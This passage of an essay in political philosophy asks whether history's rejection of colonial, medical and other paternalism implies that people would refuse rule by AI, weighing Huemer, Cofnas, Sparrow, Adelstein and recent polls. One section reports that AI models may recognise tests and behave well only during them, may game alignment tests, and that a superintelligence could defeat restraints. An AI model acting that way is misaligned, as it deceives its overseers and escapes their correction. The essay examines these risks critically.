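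Others cannot accept the conclusion. Weltman quotes Margaret Moore, a theorist of territorial rights, who writes that people often treat the injustice of colonial rule, like that of slavery, as "one of the fixed points of our moral compass". Whether such a firm reaction is evidence depends on what caused it.

### Where the intuitions come from

Valentini offers a way to explain the reaction without accepting it. Real takeovers are usually violent and greedy, so people do well to oppose them all. People whose intuitions were formed by those cases will also object to Sweden's imaginary takeover of Canada, and she calls that reaction "a false positive". Weltman suspects much the same. If they are right, the thought experiments are not separate evidence about good rulers, because the intuitions reflect what people already know about bad ones. Counting both the intuitions and the history as evidence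 would then count the history twice.

The examples partly support this suspicion. Stilz imagined France, which ruled Algeria for more than a century, annexing a neighboring country. Few readers can consider that case without thinking of what France did in Algeria. When the example involves Sweden and Canada, which have no such past, even philosophers who study colonialism disagree about whether anything is wrong. The surveys about imaginary societies had a similar problem.

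But some of the intuitions are hard to trace to empire. Renzo objects to an outsider who imposes the upbringing he himself favoured, and Stilz objects to a dean who imposes the candidate she preferred. Neither reaction has anything to do with King Leopold. In the German puzzle experiment, people paid to keep their own solution even though they had no worse result to fear. Valentini also accepts that some readers will stay uneasy about Swedish Canada even after taking the description at face value. Their unease proves little by itself, because an optical illusion also persists after it has been measured. And people learn about meddling from bosses and relatives as well as from governors.

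The small cases are therefore partly independent evidence that authorship matters, but the colonial cases add much less to the historical record than the philosophers who proposed them suppose. None of these philosophers reports asking a wider public, so it is also unclear how many people share their intuitions.

Even the good intuitions are little evidence of how much authorship is worth. Stilz, Valentini and Renzo mostly ask whether people could object to a foreign government that was as just as their own. If the two are equally good, a very slight preference for self-rule is enough reason to object. They do not ask how much poorer, sicker or less safe Libyans should be willing to be to avoid French rule. They would have to answer that question if they considered a ruler who governed far better than people govern themselves.

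Most of the imaginary rulers also impose themselves, so the intuition against them may be more about force than about who governs afterwards. Valentini illustrates Ypi's view with a slave who agreed to his position and whose master is entirely benevolent, and she expects many people to object even to this. Of these cases, it is the closest to an electorate that votes for a good and permanent ruler. Pettit's theory condemns the arrangement because the slave remains at the master's mercy, whereas Stilz's might permit the political version for as long as people freely went on affirming it. Most of the objection would disappear if the slave could leave whenever he liked, but the case would then hardly count as slavery.

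## Whether a trend in moral opinion shows where reflection leads

For most of history people admired conquerors, and few people now would defend conquest in public. One premise of the argument about AI is that changes like this result from moral reflection. The inference is that more reflection would move opinion further in the same direction. But a long trend can still stop. Children grow for fifteen years or more, and nobody could tell from the early measurements alone that their growth will stop. Whether opinion would keep moving against paternalism depends on what has caused the change so far.

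### Huemer's argument from moral progress

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that moral opinion has become more liberal over the centuries because liberal values are objectively correct. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing "gratuitous coercion and violence". His evidence includes Europe's murder rate, which fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also cites the end of legal slavery in every country, the decline of torture, votes for women, the spread of democracy and the end of the British and French empires. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

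Huemer's opponents are antirealists, who believe that there are no objective moral truths or that nobody knows them. Many of them say that moral beliefs come from genes, emotions and culture. Huemer replies that genes change far too slowly to explain why open racism became unacceptable in the United States within a few decades. Culture can change that fast, but he asks why so many cultures changed in the same way. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but votes for women and the decline of torture would each need a different explanation. These changes all fit one moral outlook, continued for centuries and reached almost every country. He thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if they had separate causes.

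He also explains how societies could discover moral truths even if those truths don't cause anything. People can work out some of them by reasoning, as they can in mathematics, although upbringing and emotion often distort their judgment. At any time, a few people have slightly more accurate moral views than those around them. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so opinion moves a little in their direction, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

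If this is right, history is a slow kind of collective reflection, and it is reasonable to expect the trend to continue. But Locke's example also shows that a trend can be poor evidence of where it will end. Someone extrapolating from his views might have predicted toleration only for believers. Later reformers could move beyond today's attachment to self-government too.

Huemer's three liberal values also do not settle whether a good ruler would be objectionable. A ruler could treat everyone as equals and never coerce anyone gratuitously, but still make all the important decisions. Of the three values, only respect for dignity might rule this out, and people disagree about whether it does. Huemer's account of decolonization is also too generous to the British. He writes that Britain had the power to defend its empire but gave it up because "the British had a conscience". Iain Macleod, the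 colonial secretary, did not think Britain could have held Africa by force.

### Explanations that need no moral truths

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts that there has been a trend but attributes it to self-interest and empathy. Most people in a harsh hierarchy dislike being abused and resist when they can, but often only for themselves. The American colonists who declared that all men were created equal kept slaves, and the French revolutionaries refused women political equality and executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of women's rights. Cofnas asks why these men did not see that equality applied to other people, if they had discovered a truth about it. Empathy then extends the gains, because as societies become safer, people have less reason to fear each other and find cruelty harder to bear. Self-interest and empathy would both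 have these effects whether or not liberalism was true.

He explains the decline in violence in a similar way. Signs of violent injury appear on 13.4 percent of pre-Columbian hunter-gatherer skeletons, compared with 2.7 percent of skeletons from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities. He doubts that people who moved to cities suddenly discovered that murder was wrong, and thinks their governments were just better at keeping the peace. He also cites a man from the Auyana people of New Guinea, who said that life had improved under Australian colonial rule because "a man could now eat without looking over his shoulder". This example bears directly on paternalism because the man was praising a government he had not chosen, but he was comparing it with constant raids, not with an equally peaceful government of his own.

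Cofnas's account mostly supports the bad-rule explanation, but some of his evidence counts against it. In every nomadic foraging society anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take direct orders from other men. He thinks people lived like this for most of human history, until farming allowed much larger populations and brought hierarchies back. If so, people disliked taking orders long before anyone had a theory of self-government. These societies also lived as far apart as the Amazon and Australia, so they had little chance to copy each other. But Cofnas thinks the men were protecting themselves from bullies, and women in these societies usually had less political influence. A forager who could give orders would probably have served himself, so the men's refusal is weak evidence about a ruler who serves other people's interests.

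Cofnas also discusses the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who thinks contact between societies explains much of the agreement. Countries that trade, share information and have been through the same world wars are likely to develop similar values, and those values may be liberal partly by accident. The trends also affected one another, so their direction is less of a coincidence than Huemer supposes. People who opposed slavery had reason to oppose racism, for example, and colonies that became independent often held elections.

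Antirealists can explain the role of reasoning too. Most people want their moral views to be consistent, so once men had claimed the vote as a right, they found it harder to say why women should not have it. Consistency alone does not favour inclusion, because a country could also become consistent by taking the vote away from most men. Pressure from those left out and lessons from particular events helped determine whether a country extended the vote or restricted it.

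The timing of reform also seems to fit antirealism better. Critics condemned slavery long before abolitionists had much success, and abolition may have had to wait until employers could rely on wage labour. Groups demanding fair treatment drove reform more often than experts solving moral puzzles did. A realist can reply that seeing a wrong is not enough to end it, and that the people who suffer from it may see it most clearly. That is reasonable, but if realism is compatible with early criticism, late reform and later relapses, then none of these gives it much support.

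Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees with Cofnas that the trend is not evidence for moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants. But he thinks it supports another kind of moral truth, about how people can rationally pursue their own goals. Oppressed people tend to organise and rebel, which gives their rulers a reason to treat them better. Over generations, almost everyone does better under liberal arrangements. He cites the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that rational people should cooperate on fair terms because others would not freely accept anything else. On this view, people who pursue their long-term interests are finding out what morality requires.

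Arvan can explain the trend without mysterious moral facts, but history would look the same if people had simply pursued their interests and nobody had called the result moral truth. He also concedes that some tyrants and slaveholders may have benefited from illiberal rule throughout their lives. Whether his theory supports paternalism depends on what people want. Someone who cared only about health and income would have a reason to accept a ruler who reliably provided more of both, while someone who wanted to make her own decisions would have a reason to refuse.

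### If reflection only draws out people's own values

The history can be useful even if there are no moral truths beyond people's own values. Idealized reflection does not depend on such truths, so whether people would want to govern themselves after reflecting becomes a psychological question.

On this view, a value's humble origin does not discredit it. A woman may value her country's independence only because her grandparents fought for it, but that does not make her mistaken. She would be mistaken, though, if she wanted independence only because she believed that every foreign ruler steals. In that case, good evidence that a foreign ruler is honest should change her mind. If she still wants independence after seeing it, she values it for some other reason. The Germans who paid to keep their own solution to a puzzle are useful evidence because they knew that the solution they were offered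 was identical to theirs.

Without moral truths, though, there is less reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusion. In the surveys by Adserà and colleagues, Argentines cared much more about free elections than Singaporeans did. Better information might close some of that gap, but an Argentine and a Singaporean could both reflect perfectly and still disagree. The argument about AI could then show at most that many people, perhaps most, would refuse to be governed by AI.

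The existence of moral truths would not guarantee that people who knew them would prefer self-government either. If only happiness mattered, people who knew this and acted on it would welcome any ruler who made everyone happier.

### Why past agreement might not last

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that people would probably not come to share the same moral views and act on them, even with far more time and help to think. It also argues that liberal values may have spread for reasons that give little basis for expecting further agreement.

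The spread of anti-paternalist values may have been a historical accident. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. This is hard to test because the world has had only one history.

Economic conditions may also have favoured liberal values, perhaps because industrial and post-industrial societies that held them grew richer. That advantage could disappear if AI made human labour economically worthless. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) gives this explanation some support, finding that countries with similar incomes per person have held similar values over the past forty years. But income is not the whole explanation, since India became a democracy while poor and mostly rural, and the Gulf monarchies became rich without becoming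 democracies.

Pressure to conform is the third possibility. Countries with unusual values may find it harder to trade and be more likely to end up at war. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890. The federal government had been pressing it to do so, and the church's president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Governments that gave up colonies to avoid condemnation may similarly have come to believe their own speeches. Their later belief could be sincere without being a product of reflection.

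People may also agree about autonomy because it is useful. Forethought points out that health, wealth and autonomy help with almost any goal, so people who want very different things can all value them. Once those needs are met, their deeper disagreements will matter more. This is a serious problem for the argument about AI, because if most people want to make their own decisions only because that usually gets them better results, they may stop wanting to when someone else can reliably do better.

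More reflection could drive people apart. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that its present agreement may not show that people would agree after much more. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to stray from their present views. They might then ignore the result. For example, someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that after countless years of thought she would spend the money on strangers, but she will probably still buy the present.

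The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection has no common direction, but people who correct different false beliefs should end up closer together, at least on the questions those beliefs affected. Forethought also asks for much more agreement than the argument about AI needs. It asks whether people would agree on a nearly ideal future, down to which experiences are most worth having. The argument about AI needs them to agree only on keeping a say in how they are governed, and they may do so even if they disagree deeply about what is valuable. That disagreement may even give them more reason to keep a say, since no single ruler could give all of them what they want.

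### Whether the trend is real and general

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. For each of 40 values, they calculated every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how spread out these averages were. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 values. It grew most for values concerning individual freedom versus obedience, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable (up 141 percent) and whether euthanasia is (up 61 percent).

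One question about paternalism itself was whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first survey in each country and the most recent, the share of people who said it was fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

On the seven values that diverged most, the gaps grew mainly because people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more liberal while average opinion in Asia and Africa hardly changed. These results therefore do not show that the world has turned against liberal values. Huemer could reply that countries in Asia and Africa will follow, and the gaps did stop growing in the later surveys. But he describes a trend that affects virtually every country, and forty years of better education and communications did not produce such a trend on these questions. None of the seven values concerns who should govern, although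 abortion, suicide and euthanasia all raise questions about individual authorship.

Political institutions have recently moved away from self-government. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. The level of democracy in the average country has fallen by 10 percent since its peak in 2012 and is back to its 1995 level. The level experienced by the average person has fallen further because several very populous countries have become less democratic.

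Huemer used data that ended in 2011 and wrote that democracy seemed "poised to take over the globe". He counts the spread of democratic institutions as evidence that moral beliefs improved, so he can't dismiss their recent decline by saying that institutions can decline without anyone changing their mind. The decline is still short compared with the two centuries before it.

### Where paternalism has grown

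Rules that protect people from their own choices have often become stricter while colonial rule and guardianship declined. Before 1938, Americans could buy almost any medicine except narcotics without a prescription. Germany introduced compulsory old-age insurance in 1889. Australia has required employers to pay into workers' retirement accounts since 1992 and raised the rate to 12 percent of pay in 2025. The Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970, and most of the world has followed. Compulsory treatment for mental illness and addiction has also expanded in parts of North America.

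Not all the changes made the law stricter. Many countries have legalised contraception, attempted suicide and homosexuality, and some have legalised cannabis. The stricter rules are also not purely paternalistic, since seat belts save hospitals money and pensions reduce the number of old people who need public support. But voters have clearly not developed a general objection to being protected from themselves.

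In American medicine, consent law gave patients a veto over treatment in the same century that prescription laws took away choices they used to have. A patient can refuse almost any drug her doctor recommends, but she can buy thousands of drugs only with a prescription. Some patients have objected, including AIDS activists in the 1980s who demanded earlier access to experimental drugs, but no mass movement has tried to abolish prescriptions.

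This supports the standing explanation, because these rules apply to nearly everyone. It counts against a simple version of the authorship explanation, in which people dislike any limit on their own choices. It is compatible with a strong desire for collective authorship, since voters can limit their own choices and later change the law. But voters leave most decisions about particular drugs to expert regulators and seem content with this.

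### What the exemption of children implies

Children are the largest group openly governed for their own good. In some ways adults now have more control over them than in the past. The United States raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019, and England and Wales raised the minimum age for marriage to 18 in 2023. Since December 2025 Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for similar limits in November 2025. Children have also gained some authority. Many democracies lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 around 1970, and the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard and requires that their views be given more weight as they mature.

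Almost nobody thinks that five-year-olds should govern themselves, including people who campaigned against other kinds of paternalism. The competence explanation predicts this. Colonized people, women and disabled people often objected to being treated like children because they were not children, and most of them took it for granted that treating children that way was fine.

A defender of the authorship explanation can accept all of this by saying that people have a claim to make their own decisions only if they are able to make them, which makes competence a condition for authorship rather than a rival explanation. The two explanations still differ over someone who can make a decision but would make it worse than a guardian would. The law generally requires only that adults be capable enough, so a woman keeps control of her savings even if her neighbour is a better investor.

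English law treats teenagers differently from adults. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 who understands a treatment well enough can consent to it without her parents. But in *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court could overrule a 16-year-old with anorexia who refused treatment, even if she was competent to decide. The trial judge had found that she was, although the appeal judges doubted it. If competence were all that mattered, a competent girl's refusal would be final, but the judges were prepared to override it because she was young and in danger.

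Children also provide something close to a test of reflection. They grow up, learn more and reason better, and most adults don't wish they had governed themselves at five. Better-informed people can evidently approve of having been ruled. But parental authority shrinks as children grow and eventually ends, and few adults would go back to it.

### Movements that learned from one another

The historical record is persuasive partly because very different people rejected paternalism in four areas of life, but they did not do so independently. The women who wrote the *Declaration of Sentiments* in 1848 modelled it on the American Declaration of Independence. Gandhi wrote admiringly about British suffrage campaigners in 1906, while he was organising Indians in South Africa. In *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, first published in the early 1970s, American feminists taught women to question their doctors.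 Vic Finkelstein, who helped found UPIAS, had gone to prison in South Africa for opposing apartheid.

Cofnas gives an even more direct example. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard someone read out the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.

Societies that influence one another can't count as separate cases, which researchers who compare societies call Galton's problem. Jackson and Medvedev had to adjust for it because neighbouring countries tend to have similar values. A movement that borrows an argument still provides some evidence about where reflection leads, since people have to decide that the argument fits their own lives before they take it up, but it is weaker evidence than the first movement to use the argument.

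A calculation in odds shows how much this can matter. For two competing explanations,

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is under the first explanation ÷ how likely it is under the second).

Suppose, for illustration, that the authorship explanation and a rival start at even odds, and that a movement against paternalism is twice as likely under the authorship explanation as under the rival. Four independent movements would double the odds four times, to 16 to 1. If three of them copied the first, and would have done so under either explanation, only the first would count, and the odds would be 2 to 1.

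| Assumption | Calculation | Odds in favour of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent movements | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 16 to 1 |
| One movement and three partial copies | 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | About 3.5 to 1 |
| One movement and three exact copies | 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Four movements that the rival predicts equally well | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 |

The choice of cases also matters, because a list of four kinds of paternalism that declined leaves out the kinds that grew. If the spread of seat belt laws is half as likely under the authorship explanation as under its rival, it cancels out the evidence from one of the movements.

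The most serious problem is in the last row of the table. Most colonial governments exploited or neglected their subjects, so revolts against them are about as likely under the bad-rule explanation as under the authorship explanation. A hundred more revolts against cruel governors would leave the odds between the two unchanged, even if none of the rebels had heard of the others. A single revolt against a ruler whom everyone agreed was good might be five times as likely under the authorship explanation, and would move the odds to 5 to 1. Norway's departure from its union with Sweden comes closest to such a case, but it is about as likely under the standing explanation as under the authorship explanation.

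## Whether the record applies to rule by AI

Nobody has lived under an AI government, so the historical record is evidence about AI rule only through the reasons people had for rejecting human rulers. Only some of those reasons would apply to an AI that governed well.

### Showing that an AI is trustworthy

If colonized people and patients objected only to exploitation, neglect and deceit, they would not have objected to an honest ruler who looked after them, but they would still have needed a way to recognise one. King Leopold presented his venture in the Congo as a campaign against the slave trade, and many Europeans believed him.

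Much of the evidence about today's AI systems comes from the companies that build them. In its *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The company also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This matters for rule by AI because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the company's own rating of the risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

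Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They judged that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

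Once an AI was able to govern, its weakness would no longer keep it safe, and that is when the reassurance would be needed. Its behavior while weak would be little evidence of how it would use power, just as a governor's behavior without soldiers is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Outside scrutiny also depends on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave evaluators much more access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. American doctors in 1847 answered only to their own consciences, whereas AI companies now allow some outside review, largely on their own terms.

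Better access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

Some people who know the models well trust their values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after idealized reflection with what a typical human would want. evhub calls the choice close and would probably pick Claude, but is seriously worried about future models. So the bad-rule objection could stop applying, but nobody has yet shown that it should be dropped.

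### When the ruler really is more able

Colonial officials wrongly said that Africans could not run a government, but an AI's claim to govern better than people might be true. If people objected to colonial rule only because the officials were wrong, their objection would be weaker against rule by AI.

How far it weakens depends on the claim. Under the law, adults generally need only be capable enough to make their own decisions, so being more able would not entitle an AI to rule. Defenders of AI rule therefore have a stronger case if they argue that people will not be capable enough. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) does this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that if technology advances very fast, some decisions may come too quickly for any human to think them through. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

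The essay also makes the comparative argument through chess, where an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make him play worse. But voters disagree about what counts as a good society, while chess players agree on what counts as winning. Lady Hale's point about childbirth applies here, since an expert can be right about the risks and still choose wrongly for someone with different values.

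Adelstein would answer that the AIs must be good at ethics too, and proposes checking this before any handoff. Professional philosophers could judge whether AIs had surpassed the best human philosophers. AIs could also run companies and advise on high-stakes decisions before they ran countries or made such decisions themselves. These tests are more serious than any that colonial powers set themselves. Even so, Adelstein's interview on Forethought's podcast raised the question of whether anyone could recognise superhuman philosophy, since it is hard to judge work beyond one's own level.

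Past paternalists also usually promised that their authority would end. Mandates were supposed to prepare peoples to govern themselves, and parents' authority ends when their children grow up. People would not catch up with an AI that kept improving, so its claim to rule would get stronger every year. Anyone who accepts authority over children because it is temporary would need a different reason to accept rule by AI.

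### Sparrow's kind owner

Whether the standing explanation applies to AI depends on whether being ruled by a machine is like being ruled by a master. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, says that it is. He begins with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if computers took control, people would survive at their sufferance and might, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers have responded by asking how to make a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Sparrow thinks even a friendly one would enslave us.

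He relies on Pettit's account of domination but replaces the gentle master's slave with a pet. A dog may roam the whole house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

Sparrow then considers how an AI might escape the charge. It might interfere only for people's good, but Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might instead find out what people want and carry it out, like an executive serving a legislature. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and they have to be able to stop it if they are unconvinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Most writers who take superintelligence seriously expect that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, so it would listen to people only because it chose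 to.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that wants to serve humanity and will never want to change that desire. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas of liberty to their limits, but he concludes that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be a genuine agent. He also warns that an AI with a fixed idea of human interests might do great damage when people's own idea of them changed.

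If an AI dominated us just because it could overpower us if it wanted to, then by the same reasoning armies would dominate the citizens of almost every democracy, since they could overthrow the government if enough soldiers wanted to. But few people think that the Norwegian army dominates Norwegians. The philosopher Thomas Simpson makes a similar objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), arguing that a large enough group of citizens can always overpower anyone.

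A republican can answer that each soldier faces courts, officers and comrades who might refuse to join in, whereas nothing outside its own will would constrain a superintelligence. That difference is real, but people value courts and divided command largely because they make abuse unlikely. A true guarantee against abuse would make it less likely than any court could, so anyone who still objected would be objecting to a danger that didn't exist.

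In practice, nobody could guarantee that a ruling AI would stay friendly. People would have some evidence that it was friendly, but they would live with some doubt for as long as it ruled. Sparrow expects them to pander to it, as cats and dogs please their owners in order to eat, and to find it hard to plan while wondering how it will react. His argument would be weak if the AI were certain to stay friendly, but it is strong against an AI that merely seems friendly, which is the only kind METR's reviewers could have been looking at.

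Standing also includes rank, and here a machine differs from a human master. Frederick Douglass was insulted because he was denied a vote that other men had. An AI that ruled everybody alike would not mark any group as inferior to another, and few people feel degraded because a calculator is better at arithmetic. The insult would return if AIs had votes and humans did not, or if a small group controlled the AI and only appeared to be subject to it.

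Even Sparrow does not treat freedom from domination as absolute. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls the prospect "threat rather than promise". He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

### Authorship and the case for handing off

Even if the AI were honest, able and safe, people would still live under decisions they had not made, so the authorship objection remains. An AI could weaken the objection by asking permission, as many patients want their doctors to. It might, for example, draft laws for voters to accept or refuse.

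Adelstein thinks a human veto is not good enough, because people would reject the advice that mattered most. He expects that if AIs told people to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, most people would ignore them. He wants most high-stakes decisions to be made by AIs that reflect on ethics and change their minds.

Much of this is not paternalism, since the animals and future minds he wants to protect are not the people he would overrule. Patients won the right to refuse treatment for themselves, and that history doesn't support a right to neglect someone else. A person could reject every kind of paternalism and still accept a handoff to AI to protect third parties. But rulers have used this justification before, including the European powers that conquered parts of Africa in the name of ending the slave trade.

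Adelstein responds to the complaint that a handoff would disenfranchise humans. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only as a means to good decisions. He argues that people already elect representatives instead of deciding everything themselves, that few people object to children being unable to vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. He adds that if self-government does matter, AIs that reason better than people would realise this and act accordingly.

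The comparison with representatives is the best of these, because it shows that people can give up most decisions without feeling ruled. But people choose their representatives and can dismiss them. The cancer example leaves out that a patient can refuse the treatment the experts developed. The suggestion that AIs would respect self-government if it were important puts people in the position of colonial subjects, who had to wait for their ruler to decide whether they should govern themselves.

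His most original argument is that withholding power from AIs could disenfranchise more beings than handing it to them would. He expects nearly all future beings with experiences to be digital minds, and cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. If they can be happy or suffer, a society that gave them no political rights would exclude almost everyone. Giving them those rights would be an ordinary liberal reform, but it would also hand power to AIs because they would so greatly outnumber humans.

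He draws a different lesson from the same history that the argument against AI rule uses. He points out that almost every past society oppressed people on the basis of race, sex or religion, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. On this reading, people extended moral consideration to more and more groups over the last two centuries, and digital minds are the next group to include.

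The documents support inclusion in shared institutions at least as well as they support a general rejection of outside rule. Chartists, suffragists and many African leaders under France asked to join existing institutions. That humans would be outvoted is not a good objection, because white Rhodesians would have been outvoted too, and that did not justify denying Black Rhodesians the vote.

One better answer is that nobody knows whether digital minds would have experiences at all. Another comes from a reader who replied to the essay on Forethought's newsletter. Whoever controls AIs can rewrite them completely, so powerful people could create huge numbers of digital minds that voted as their makers wished. Blackstone had a similar worry about poor men's votes, although a landlord could only threaten a tenant and had no way to rewrite his mind.

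Adelstein replied that AIs under the sway of companies or states would presumably not be virtuous, so his proposal would not apply to them. The critic answered that a company could make its AIs virtuous to win people's trust and then change them after the handoff. The essay suggests a partial safeguard in which AIs from several rival companies must agree on a plan while human and AI investigators look for collusion. This would help against one dishonest company, but less against a state that could pressure all the companies.

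### Control of one's own life

Another reader distinguished people's agency in their own lives from humanity's control over the biggest questions in society. The reader wrote that most people already have almost no political power, and that they might live more freely than they do today even under "a benevolent Emperor Claudius".

An AI emperor of this kind could give patients, and most disabled people, the control over their own lives that they had demanded. But the residents of Le Court had fought over who ran the home as well as over bedtimes, and a generous manager could have satisfied them only on bedtimes. Nkrumah and Emmeline Pankhurst were asking to make the laws, so an emperor could have given them very little of what they wanted.

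The two kinds of authorship are also hard to keep apart. The women who met in 1848 wanted to keep their own wages, and the law that gave those wages to their husbands was a public decision. Private freedom under an emperor lasts only as long as his policy does, and Nero succeeded the real Claudius. An AI need not die, but its developers might replace it with a new version.

Adelstein proposes a compromise that answers much of this objection. Humans could keep full control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe, which most people care little about. There is hardly anything in the record against that arrangement in itself, because no movement against paternalism ever demanded a say over distant galaxies. Humans would keep collective as well as individual authorship in the places where they lived. Sparrow's objection would remain, because the AIs would be far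 more powerful than humans and only their goodwill would keep them from interfering in the solar system.

### Polls about AI in place of officials

In late 2025, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,496 likely American voters under 40 three questions that came close to asking about a handoff of power to AI (*Toplines*, 2025). One asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. The other two asked about individual rights and the world's largest armed forces.

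| What the AI system would control | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Which rights individuals and families have | 36% | 56% | 9% |
| The world's largest militaries | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Forty-one percent is a lot of support for abolishing most of what legislatures do, but the poll's wording encouraged it. Before the question about lawmakers, the pollsters told people that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians. Before the question about rights, they said that many were dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and they described the military proposal as a way to reduce deaths in war. More people also strongly opposed giving AI control of policy (34 percent) than strongly supported it (20 percent).

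The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, co-sponsored the survey. Donald Kendal of the institute linked the result to young voters' belief that the current system is failing them (Washington Times, 2025). If he is right, the poll supports the bad-rule explanation, since these voters would be turning to AI for relief from bad government. They were not told whether they could take the power back.

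Support for AI rule dates back to at least 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would have preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. Comparing this figure with Rasmussen's can't show a trend, because Rasmussen surveyed young Americans.

American adults as a whole seem warier. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 of them in spring 2026 about their trust in AI. Twenty-three percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64 percent trusted it not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32 and 56 percent. YouGov asked about AI as it is, whereas Rasmussen asked people to imagine that it had improved. Some respondents who distrust AI now might accept a better system, and others might refuse one however good it was.

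Some of the distrust may be directed at the people behind AI. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 adults. About 78 percent felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, and 63 percent agreed that it mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations.

### Taking power back

Adelstein accepts that an early handoff should be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But he does not think irreversibility counts especially against AI. Humans can lock in bad institutions too, and he sees no obvious reason why power that starts with people and may pass to AIs is less risky than the reverse.

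His own estimates help to show why it might be. He guesses that a future without a handoff would have less than 1 percent of the value of the best one. Let the human-run future be worth 1, a successful handoff 100 and a failed one 0. If p is the probability of success, then

value of a permanent handoff = 100p,

so it beats permanent human rule whenever p is above 1 percent. Hardly anyone would take those odds, and Adelstein doesn't recommend them. He wants strong evidence of alignment first. Waiting is sensible because people who still have power can hand it over later. If ten more years of research would raise p from 60 to 95 percent, waiting raises the expected value from 60 to 95, less whatever the delay costs. After a failed handoff there may be no later decision to make. Humans could still use the ten years to entrench something terrible, which is one of the costs of delay, but they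 would not lose the option merely by waiting.

People who threw off earlier paternalists usually had something the ruler needed, or friends outside.

| Ruler | What the ruler needed from the ruled | How people gained control |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial governments | Taxes, labour and soldiers | Strikes, revolts and pressure from abroad |
| Elites who kept the vote to themselves | Labour, taxes and military service | Petitions, unrest and political bargaining |
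| Doctors | Patients' cooperation | Refusals, lawsuits and new laws |
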